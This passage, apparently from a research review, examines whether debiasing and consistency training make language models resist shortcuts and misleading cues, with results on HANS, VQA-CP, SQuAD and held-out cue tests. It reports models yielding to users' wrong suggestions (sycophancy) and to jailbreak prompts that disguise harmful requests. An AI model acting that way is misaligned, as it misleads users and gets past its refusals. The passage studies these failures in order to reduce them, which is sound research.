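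Lamparth and colleagues also separate substitution from what they call overcorrection. In substitution, some other unwanted feature of the model's responses changes and their true quality doesn't improve. In overcorrection, quality falls without any such change. They prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish either outcome from success, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known, because training leads the model to write different responses from those in the set. A tester therefore has to examine what the trained model produces and track several features at once. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out both failures.

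A fix can also overcorrect the bias it targets. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between a wrong answer to a maths problem and a correct one, which was either concise or padded to more than twice the length. An older reward model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to avoid a preference for length, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. The data selection may have caused this reversal, but other differences between the models could have contributed.

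### Why consistency training may behave differently

A model seems less likely to replace one shortcut with another in consistency training than in debiasing, because the training target is its own answer to the clean prompt, not a label that other shortcuts also predict. A cue that never appears in the training data can't help the model reproduce that answer, so training doesn't reward relying on it more.

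Features that appear in both prompts, such as the order of the answer options, already influence the target. If a model tends to choose the first option when it doesn't know the answer, consistency training will teach it to keep doing so on the wrapped prompt. If this reasoning is right, old weaknesses should mostly persist at about the same strength.

General damage remains possible, and a drop in accuracy on clean prompts would be one sign of it. If clean accuracy does not drop but the model follows a held-out cue more often than before, damage is an unlikely cause and the argument against substitution is much weaker. Assistants have shown some negative transfer between types of failure, which a later section examines.

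## Whether the out-of-distribution gains held up

The best debiasing methods raised BERT's score on HANS by about seven points. But random variation between training runs can also change that score, and so can choosing a method's settings based on HANS results. A larger model may score higher with no debiasing at all. A gain on sentences that researchers wrote to expose a shortcut also may not carry over to text that wasn't designed to mislead.

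### Variation between training runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. All runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Their scores were also similar on the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the right answer, but varied on the others.

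| HANS pairs where the heuristic is wrong | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 |
| Subject-object swaps (part of lexical overlap) | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |

Someone who trained a single BERT could have concluded that it never detects a swapped subject and object, or that it does so two times out of three. McCoy and colleagues think that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, so small chance differences determine which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models, in which Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did well on the overlap pairs lay in a different low-loss region of weight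 space from those that did badly.

Whether debiasing gains exceed this kind of luck depends on how much the overall HANS score varies between runs. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean of 62.3% over ten BERT training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Clark and colleagues had raised the score from 62.4% to 69.2% with reweighting, but they gave no spread. If each of their scores came from one run and varied as much as Zhou's, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.5 \approx 2.1$ points. Reweighting's gain of 6.8 points is about three times that, and product of experts' gain of 5.5 points is about two and a half times, but learned-mixin's gain of 1.6 points is smaller than one standard deviation and could easily be luck.

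Those ratios may be too high. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance between their runs and suspected that combining two models increased it. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT five times and got almost the same mean, 62.5%, but they give the standard deviation as 3.4 in one place and 0.2 in another. If 3.4 is right, even the gain from reweighting is only 1.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs.

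The separate scores for each heuristic are more convincing, and they show that debiasing changed BERT's behavior by more than luck could. Product of experts got 63% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 69% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right, while none of the 100 ordinary models exceeded 14% and 24%, respectively. Debiasing also made BERT worse on entailed overlap pairs. Product of experts got only 54% of them right, while every ordinary model got at least 93%.

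Baseline scores also differ between labs, so a new method's score means little unless the same lab has also trained the baseline. BERT scored 53.8% on HANS in the original HANS experiments, an average of about 57% over the 100 runs, and about 62% in several other labs. The gap between the lowest and highest baselines is larger than any of the debiasing gains in Clark and colleagues' comparison. Tu and colleagues credit longer training for their higher baseline. They made 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four, and accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass, long after accuracy on MNLI had levelled off. But Clark and colleagues reached the same baseline with BERT's default settings, so training length can't explain all of the difference.

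### Why 30,000 test pairs don't settle the matter

HANS has 30,000 pairs, which should make random variation tiny. Zhou and colleagues explain why it doesn't. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a trained model gets test item $i$ right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The variance of accuracy across training runs is then

$$\text{Var}(\text{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \text{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

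Accuracy varies between training runs partly because each answer varies by itself and partly because some answers change together. For BERT on HANS, the first source alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the actual standard deviation is 1.51. On MNLI, the two figures are 0.18 and 0.24. HANS pairs from the same template differ only in a few nouns and verbs, so a model that changes its answer to one tends to change its answer to all of them. These figures imply that HANS compares training runs only about as precisely as a test of 130 unrelated items would.

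Scores vary less between training runs on test sets taken from people's ordinary writing. BERT's standard deviation on the hard part of SNLI was 0.40 points. If the hard part of MNLI is about as stable, Mahabadi and colleagues' gain of 1.6 points there is better evidence than a gain of the same size on HANS. Scores on many cue tests for assistants are unstable, like those on HANS, because the tests attach the same few remarks to thousands of questions. Training the assistant several times would show more about how much of a gain could be due to chance than adding another thousand questions would.

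### Choosing settings by looking at the test

Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. Zhou and colleagues found that this method is of little use for choosing a version that does well on challenge sets. During training, scores on MNLI and SNLI rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.95, but their correlations with scores on most challenge sets were much lower.

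Zhou and colleagues then chose among the saved versions by their accuracy on 80% of HANS and tested the chosen ones on the remaining 20%. These averaged 64.3%, compared with 61.6% for versions chosen by accuracy on MNLI. On another set, which targets word overlap by adding an empty phrase, the same procedure raised the average from 59.9% to 66.0%. Only the choice of when to stop training differed. The resulting gain on HANS was about two-fifths of what Clark and colleagues gained from reweighting.

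Clark and colleagues report that they used the test sets to choose the strength of learned-mixin's penalty, because no suitable validation data existed. Their choices ranged from 0.005 on some of the data with planted tokens to 2.0 on SQuAD with distractors, so there was no obvious default. Without the penalty, learned-mixin gained almost nothing on SQuAD with distractors or on trivia questions about places. The product-of-experts gains on those tests are smaller but more trustworthy, because that method has no such setting to tune.

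The consequences of tuning on the test are clearest in visual question answering. Much of the work there used VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about pictures, split so that the usual answers differ between training and test. For questions that begin "What sport", for example, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A model that guesses from the question without using the picture should therefore do badly.

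Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, pointed out that the split had made the training and test answers near opposites. If most training questions of some type have the answer "no", most test questions of that type have the answer "yes". The dataset also had no validation set, and most researchers chose their settings on the test set. A method could then do well by learning to reverse the training answers, whether or not anyone intended it.

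To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that doesn't use the picture. It matches the question's first few words to one of 65 types, looks up the training answers for that type, and picks one at random, giving the rarest answers the highest probability. They also took an ordinary trained model and blocked its top-scoring answer. They then tested a more serious method, which runs the model on each question a second time with a random picture and applies a penalty of strength $\lambda$ if it gives the correct answer there.

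| Method | Yes/no | Numbers | Other questions | Whole test | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| Random answers, favouring rare ones | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| Ordinary model, top answer forbidden | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |
| Random pictures, $\lambda = 5$ | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% |
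| Random pictures, $\lambda = 12$ | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% |

On yes/no and number questions, the random program beat every published method in the comparison. Learned-mixin with the penalty, one of the strongest of those methods, scored 52.0% on the whole test, but most of its advantage over the ordinary model came from yes/no and number questions. It was only three points better on the "other" questions, where reversing the training answers rarely produces the right one.

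The two values of $\lambda$ show how tuning on the test goes wrong. A researcher who wants the best total would choose 12, where the method scores higher than at 5 on the questions that a reversal can answer and lower on the rest. With $\lambda$ at 5, the method seems to help a little, gaining two points on the "other" questions but doing moderately worse on ordinary data.

Researchers usually missed the loss in ordinary accuracy because they measured it after retraining the method on the original dataset, where the answers are more balanced and there is less to reverse. Measured that way, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. On questions held out from the model's training data, it lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same model on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

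If the cue in a test always points to a wrong answer, an assistant can pass by avoiding whatever the cue suggests. HANS is much harder to exploit in this way because half of its pairs are entailments, which is the answer its cue suggests.

Shrestha and colleagues measured how much the tuning data matters, using the photos in which hair colour is correlated with gender. They scored candidate models with a weighted average of accuracy over the groups of images:

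$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of images in group $g$. Blond men are the rarest of the four groups, with 0.86% of the training images. All groups count equally when $\alpha$ is 0, so blond men determine a quarter of the score, but they determine less than a hundredth of it when $\alpha$ is 1.

Shrestha and colleagues trained nine versions of each method with different settings and picked the best at each of seven values of $\alpha$, from −1 to 2. For reweighting by group, Group DRO and RUBi (a relative of product of experts), the chosen version's accuracy on blond men varied widely with $\alpha$. All three had beaten the standard model by seven or eight points on this task when settings were chosen using a validation score that counted every group equally. Two other methods were much less sensitive to $\alpha$,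 but neither improved on the standard model. Shrestha and colleagues also failed to reproduce the published results for Learning from Failure. With the recommended setting, that method got 86% of blond men right but did badly on everyone else.

Tuning for rare groups requires knowing which groups are rare, just as tuning on HANS requires knowing about word overlap. A developer worried about unknown cues has no data on them to tune with. The results that best predict performance on unknown cues come from methods whose designers never consulted the challenge set. One such method, Utama and colleagues' shallow learner, gained six or seven points on HANS.

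### Larger models and more text

While researchers were working on debiasing, other groups released better pretrained models. Tu and colleagues compared several of them on HANS and on PAWS, a challenge set of question pairs that use nearly the same words but often differ in meaning. They trained the models on MNLI for HANS and on duplicate questions from Quora for PAWS. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

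| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, each of the three upgrades from BERT-base raised accuracy more than the best debiasing method in Clark and colleagues' comparison, and all three also raised accuracy on MNLI, where debiasing usually lowered it. The HANS result replicates well. Zhou and colleagues got 72.5% for RoBERTa-base and 75.9% for RoBERTa-large, each with a standard deviation of about one point. But the overlap shortcut hadn't disappeared. If RoBERTa-large still got nearly all the entailed pairs right, as BERT did, its score of 77% means it got little more than half of the non-entailed pairs right.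 On PAWS, larger models hardly helped.

Tu and colleagues suspected that the better models were learning more from the few counterexamples in their training data. MNLI contains 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. (The HANS paper counted only 261 counterexamples, presumably because it used different criteria.) To test the idea, Tu and colleagues removed more and more of the non-entailed pairs, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did no better than the model without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random did no harm.

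By then they had removed about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 clearest cases, so the experiment doesn't show that a few hundred examples explain everything. Removing those pairs also made overlap a more reliable sign of entailment, so it strengthened the shortcut as well as removing the evidence against it. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining alone had taught these models to ignore overlap.

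In a second experiment, Tu and colleagues trained BERT on the Quora task together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, and its PAWS score rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they removed 228 non-duplicate pairs with complete word overlap from the 364,000 pairs in the Quora data, the score fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%, and so did removing the 727 overlap counterexamples from MNLI. The extra datasets therefore helped mainly by letting BERT learn more from the few counterexamples in the training data for the task it was tested on.

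The same approach raised BERT's HANS score from 62.5% to 68.2%, close to the best debiasing results, and lowered its MNLI score by less than a point. It didn't require a bias-only model, although the added datasets included PAWS, which targets a similar shortcut. Nearly all of the gain was on lexical overlap pairs, the category that 85% of the 727 counterexamples belong to. RoBERTa-base gained nothing from the extra data, perhaps because it was already learning what it could from the counterexamples.

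The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern. Models that Tu and colleagues trained directly on HANS quickly reached 100% accuracy, but on PAWS they had difficulty reaching 90% even with 11,990 examples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar. These differences may explain why Quora's own 247 counterexamples improved the larger models so little.

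Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generalise better from rare patterns but "do not extrapolate to unseen patterns", which is probably too strong. Min and colleagues' swapped sentences improved BERT on relative clauses that the added pairs didn't target, though MNLI already contained some counterexamples that could have helped. Tu and colleagues' conclusion still suggests a limit for assistants. A strong model may need only a few training examples in which a cue is wrong to learn to ignore it, but the model's strength is less of a guarantee for types of cue with no such examples.

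### Text that nobody designed to mislead

A challenge set concentrates on one weakness, which may be rare in ordinary use. Researchers can also test a debiasing method on text from a new source. They have compared hundreds of ordinary models this way, but few debiased ones.

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) followed SQuAD's original procedure to make four new test sets, one each from new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on these sets.

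| Source of the new passages | Average change for models (F1) | Change for human readers (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | −3.8 | −0.1 |
| Reddit | −14.0 | −2.9 |
| Amazon | −17.4 | −3.0 |

Scores on the new Wikipedia articles were close to those on the original SQuAD test, even though researchers had been competing on that test for years. Reusing a test does little harm when it resembles the training data, because the main way to score higher is to get better at the task. The VQA-CP test instead follows a predictable rule that differs from the training data, so tuning can raise scores by fitting the model to that rule.

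The models' SQuAD scores predicted their scores on the new sources well, and better models lost less. BiDAF fell from 77.2% on SQuAD to 56.2% on Amazon reviews, BERT-large from 92.7% to 80.8%, and a version of XLNet, another pretrained model, from 94.9% to 85.7%. Miller and colleagues could not explain the drops by answer type, question grammar or the kind of reasoning required. They also tested models trained on six question-answering datasets at once. The best of these did better on Reddit and Amazon than its SQuAD score predicted, but many of the others did not.

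Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended the comparison to more than 350 models and 15 new datasets. They wanted to separate robustness from general quality, since a better model usually does better everywhere. So they fitted a trend $\beta$ that predicts a model's average score on the new datasets from its SQuAD score, using models with ordinary fine-tuning. The measure they used, effective robustness, is how far a model lies above the trend:

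$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{score on new data} - \beta(\text{score on SQuAD})$$

Awadalla and colleagues tested two robustness methods, RXF and FreeLB, and neither did noticeably better on new data than its SQuAD scores predicted. Architecture made no difference to robustness, and size wasn't strongly related to it. Larger models do better on new data, but mostly by the amount that their higher SQuAD scores predict. Awadalla and colleagues plotted a single run for most models, but repeated runs of RoBERTa-large suggested that scores vary much less between runs here than on HANS.

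The models that did rise above the trend had little or no training on SQuAD. Some answered with no examples, and others saw a few in the prompt. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of training examples for GPT-type models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores improved but effective robustness fell. A model above the trend also isn't necessarily more accurate on the new datasets. The best fully trained model did about as well on them as the best model that learned from its prompt, and scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD.

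These findings don't rule out a benefit from debiasing, because RXF and FreeLB don't target a dataset's shortcuts. They are forms of adversarial training, which makes a model withstand small disturbances to its input. For methods that use a bias-only model, the best evidence on new datasets is still the gains described earlier, which were at most about three points for Utama and colleagues' shallow learner and averaged between two and three for Wu and colleagues' four bias-only models. These gains over ordinary fine-tuning are much smaller than those on challenge sets, and a stronger pretrained model can easily produce larger ones.

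BOSS, a benchmark Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, covers more tasks. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), it has one training dataset and three out-of-distribution datasets for each of five tasks, including inference, question answering and sentiment analysis. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that models that do better on familiar data in BOSS also tend to do better on the new data. This matches the pattern in question answering, but such a correlation can't show whether debiasing adds anything.

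### Shortcuts in current models

The HANS scores for BERT and RoBERTa are outdated as a measure of what language models can do, but they still describe what happens when someone fine-tunes a small model in the ordinary way, which is common in practice. When *UNMASK* trained BERT-base this way in 2026, the model learned the shortcut again and scored slightly lower on HANS than it had in the original experiments seven years earlier.

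Evidence about large current models comes mostly from the other tests described earlier, which show that some shortcuts persist in a changed form. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro can still solve much of MNLI without its nouns. Several newer reward models disfavour long answers to maths problems, whereas an older one favoured them, and reasoning models still follow hints.

Size alone doesn't seem to prevent a model from learning a new shortcut in later training. On one instruction-following task, Shuieh and colleagues compared Llama models trained with DPO on data with a planted regularity in either 10% or 90% of examples. Going from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy by 4.2 points in the 70-billion-parameter model, 3.2 points in the 8-billion model and 1.6 points in the 3-billion model. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't suggest that the largest model was the best protected.

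## Tests of consistency training on cues left out of training

Training a model to ignore one cue usually makes it follow other cues less often, but the effect on the others is much smaller, and in one test it averaged zero. Three of the six consistency training studies discussed here tested types of cue that were absent from training. The other three mostly tested new questions, new harmful requests or new topics, though one also measured transfer between different kinds of failure.

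### What each method trains

The methods differ in what they match between the clean prompt $x$ and the wrapped prompt $\tilde x$. In the formulas below, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training.

In BCT, the original model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to give the same response $y$ to the wrapped prompt:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde x), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$$

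Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, which includes any reasoning before the answer. Chua and colleagues chose at random which option each cue pointed to, so some cues pointed to the correct answer. They wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the cue, not opposed to it.

Before developing ACT, Irpan and colleagues tried copying a model's activations on the clean prompt into its run on the wrapped prompt, which raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. ACT trains the model to produce those activations itself:

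$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x) - h_{0,t,l}(x) \big\|^2$$

The vector $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$. The average covers only the longest ending that both prompts share, because training on every token was unstable. This shared ending can include the whole question if the cue comes first, but it includes very little if the cue comes last.

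Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, introduced two more internal targets. AttCT matches attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others:

$$L_{\text{AttCT}} = \mathbb{E}_{l,h,t}\,\text{JSD}\big(A_0^{(l,h,t)}(x)\,\|\,A_\theta^{(l,h,t)}(\tilde x)\big)$$

$A^{(l,h,t)}$ is the distribution of attention from token $t$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The other method, MLPCT, matches the activations inside the network's feed-forward layers.

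Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, introduced RMCT, which matches only how often the model gives the cued answer. The rest of the response is unconstrained, so training doesn't directly discourage the model from mentioning the cue. RMCT samples many responses to each prompt and uses reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = -(\hat p - p_{\text{ref}})(a - \hat p)$$

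where $\hat p$ is the rate of the cued answer on the wrapped prompt, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its rate on the clean prompt, and $a$ is 1 if this response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives the cued answer 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. A response with the cued answer then earns $-0.4 \times 0.4 = -0.16$, and any other response earns $+0.24$. Both rewards shrink to zero as the gap closes.

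On-policy consistency training (OPCT) comes from Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. In BCT the model learns from fixed responses that the original model wrote. In OPCT it writes its own response to the wrapped prompt at each step, and a frozen copy of the original model scores every token as if the response followed the clean prompt:

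$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde x) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x)$$

Training lowers the average $\delta_t$. If the response starts to discuss the user's suggestion, the model might give the next token a probability of 0.3, while the frozen copy, whose prompt lacks the suggestion, gives it 0.001. Then $\delta_t$ is 5.7, and training makes that continuation less likely.

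Each of the six objectives involves only the trained cue, and a model can satisfy it by ignoring that cue. Whether the model also resists other cues therefore depends on how it learns to ignore the trained one, which the objective doesn't determine.

### New questions, new requests and new cue types

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues, sycophancy | Users suggesting wrong answers | The same kind of suggestion on another question set | Questions |
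| Irpan and colleagues, jailbreaks | Disguised harmful requests from one collection | Requests from two other collections | Behaviors |
| Gautam and colleagues, sycophancy | Suggested answers | The same suggestion templates | Questions |
| Han and colleagues, sycophancy | Users suggesting wrong answers | The same kind of suggestion, in 60 wordings | Questions |
| Han and colleagues, jailbreaks | 100 disguised harmful requests | 100 others | Behaviors |
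| Han and colleagues, safety warnings | Everyday questions with a hidden hazard | Hazards from other areas of life | Topics |
| Chua and colleagues | Suggested answers | Eight other cues | Cue types and questions |
| Imran and colleagues | Arguments for a wrong answer | Five other cues | Cue types and questions |
| Gupta and colleagues | Suggested answers | Five other cues | Cue types and questions |

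Consistency training transfers well to new questions. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, usually with no loss of accuracy on clean questions. BCT did better on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. In a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues say they trained on requests from HarmBench and tested on ClearHarm and WildguardTest.

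Gautam and colleagues report that AttCT cut the "held-out" BRR ratio to 0.019, averaged over five models. Gupta and colleagues checked the evaluation code and found that the test pairs new questions with the suggestion templates used in training, so the near-zero ratio doesn't show transfer to new cues. They also ran the test on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained with AttCT. The original model's BRR was 18.3 points. It fell to 0.5 after training on Gautam's data and to 6.2 after training on Gupta's data, which also contains suggested answers but not those exact templates. Training with ACT instead gave nearly the same two figures. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the change of wording alone may explain part of the gap.

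Han and colleagues trained and tested on different multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The rate of giving the user's wrong answer averaged 15.4% across three models before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. BRR fell by 76% to 85% with OPCT and by 36% to 72% with BCT. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since OPCT trained on four responses per prompt and BCT on one. Training against sycophancy with BCT also lowered one model's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT lowered them by no more than about seven.

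Both methods reduced the success rate of fixed jailbreak prompts containing unseen requests from 32–38% to 0–4%. When Han and colleagues trained an attacker against each model, almost no attacks succeeded against the OPCT model. For BCT, they imply an average success rate of 13% in the abstract but report 5% in the results.

The safety-warning task is different because only the frozen copy's prompt contains the useful text. For example, the copy reads that toddlers shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes, and the trained model learns to give that warning without being told. On hazards from unseen areas, OPCT beat ordinary fine-tuning in two of three models and matched it in the third. Han and colleagues conclude that OPCT generalizes better out of distribution. For sycophancy, their evidence covers new questions and varied wordings of one cue, so it doesn't show whether OPCT would do better on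 a new type of cue.

### One trained cue and eight others

Chua and colleagues were the first to test directly whether consistency training transfers to new types of cue. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000 questions with a suggested answer, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities. Half of the questions asked for step-by-step reasoning. The test questions came from other datasets, so the results reflect transfer to both new cues and new tasks.

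They also trained a control model on the same amount of text, using its own answers to prompts without cues. Any improvement it makes comes from further fine-tuning on its own output, not from exposure to cues. The table gives BRR in percentage points.

| Cue in the test | Before training | After self-training | After BCT | BRR ratio for BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
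| Solved example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Outcome of a bet | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Wrong answer planted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
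| Order of two texts being compared | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

(In the bet task, the model judges whether a bet was worth taking given its odds. In the solved examples, every good bet happens to win and every bad one to lose, which invites the model to go by the outcome.)

The average BRR fell from 43 to 27 points, a reduction of 37%. The control, self-training alone, lowered it to 38, so about a third of the improvement didn't depend on cues. Compared with the control, BCT still reduced held-out cue following by 29%, which is clear evidence of transfer. BCT's reduction was larger than the control's for every held-out cue except text order. Chua and colleagues also averaged eight fine-tuning runs, so their results depend less on the luck of a single run, which made many HANS scores hard to interpret. The transfer is also better than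 in debiasing on MNLI, where training against hypothesis clues did not reduce reliance on word overlap.

Similarity to the trained cue doesn't explain which cues improved. Chua and colleagues thought the wrong label and the planted answer were closest to a user's suggestion, but the ratio was 0.29 for the wrong label and 0.74 for the planted answer. The black squares are much less like a suggestion, yet their ratio was 0.41. Self-training accounts for much of the improvement on squares, since it had already lowered their BRR from 52 to 34.

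BCT barely changed the effect of text order. Chua and colleagues measured this effect by having the model compare two answers to a question and counting how often its preference changed when they swapped the answers. They suggest that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no text that the model can learn to ignore. The table supports this explanation, because text order is the only cue listed that isn't an added or altered piece of text, and the only one on which BCT did no better than self-training.

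They suggest that with planted arguments the model copies faulty reasoning from the prompt, whereas the other cues draw it towards a particular option. Consistent with this, GPT-3.5 changed its answer much less often when the user asked "Are you sure?" if it had already written out its reasoning, apparently because it repeated its earlier argument. It may also simply be that a model trained to discount bare suggestions does not learn to discount arguments, which at least look like evidence.

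The ratio for arguments also makes BCT look less effective than it was. Self-training raised the BRR from 67 to 72, while BCT lowered it to 59. This 13-point difference is the same as for the black squares. For arguments, though, the cue training had to offset the increase from fine-tuning and started from a much higher rate.

Varying the wording of the trained cue made a large difference. The average ratio on held-out cues was 0.63 after training on 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, 0.80 after training on one version, and 0.88 after self-training, the control. One version therefore produced about a third of the full set's gain over the control. Similarly, in the question-answering experiments, randomly placed distractors protected a model far better than distractors in a fixed position. Here, however, variety helped with types of cue that were absent from training, which those experiments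 didn't test.

The amount of cue training mattered less. When only 2% of 100,000 training examples contained cues, the ratio was 0.66. Training on answers without reasoning gave a ratio of 0.70 when the test allowed reasoning, so the two settings share much of what makes the model follow cues.

BCT had little effect on accuracy on clean prompts, which was 62.9% before training, 61.5% after BCT and 61.1% after self-training. But accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake as written. A model that has learned to discount what users say may do so even when the task is to repeat it.

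### Training on arguments instead

Imran and colleagues trained models on an argument for a wrong option, the cue whose effect had hardly changed in Chua's study. They compared BCT with RMCT on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They tested six cue types on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The questions and five of the cue types were not used in training.

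Both methods clearly reduced how often the models followed the trained cue, BCT more than RMCT. On the five held-out cues, the two methods did about equally well on Llama. On GPT-OSS-20B, only RMCT's average reduction was significant, mainly because of the planted earlier answer, which the model followed significantly more often after BCT and less often after RMCT. This was the only cue in the test that spanned several conversation turns.

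These questions are hard enough that a model often has to guess, and a guess can change to the cued option by chance, so small effects are difficult to measure. Gupta and colleagues ran RMCT again with the original training code and found a smaller effect on the trained cue, in the same direction. The share of questions on which the cue changed the answer fell from 65.0% to 36.2% in one training run and 35.0% in another, compared with 13% to 14% in the original logs. For the held-out cues, the rate fell from 41.9% to 37.5% in the first run and 30.9% in the second, compared with about 32% in the original logs. A developer who trained once could therefore have found anything from a marginal benefit to a reduction of about a quarter on the held-out cues.

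RMCT also learned from only 64 questions, far fewer than BCT. But it sampled 128 responses to each version of every question, so it used about four times as much computing power.

### Four methods on the same data

Results are hard to compare across these papers because each used its own data and tests. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. The only cue in training was a suggested answer, in 51 wordings. Gupta and colleagues always placed it before the question so that ACT's loss would cover the whole question. About a fifth of the suggestions were correct. The models answered with a letter and no reasoning.

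The test set pairs 465 new questions from the same datasets with the trained cue and five held-out types, giving 1,703 items. For each cue type, Gupta and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue and counted how often a cue toward a wrong answer made it give that answer. Unlike BRR, this measure leaves out questions that the model gets wrong even without the cue. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

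| Model and method | Trained cue | Held-out average | Planted earlier answer | Irrelevant fact | Wrong example label | Argument | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0 | 54.6 | 79.4 | 25.5 | 50.4 | 73.7 | 44.0 |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 39.1 | 8.6 | 51.3 | 82.3 | 29.2 |
| Gemma, ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 67.9 | 6.6 | 54.3 | 66.7 | 43.8 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 77.3 | 5.6 | 48.8 | 68.8 | 42.7 |
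| Gemma, RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 36.9 | 1.5 | 32.6 | 50.6 | 19.6 |
| Llama, original | 55.5 | 42.1 | 75.1 | 13.6 | 42.6 | 50.9 | 28.4 |
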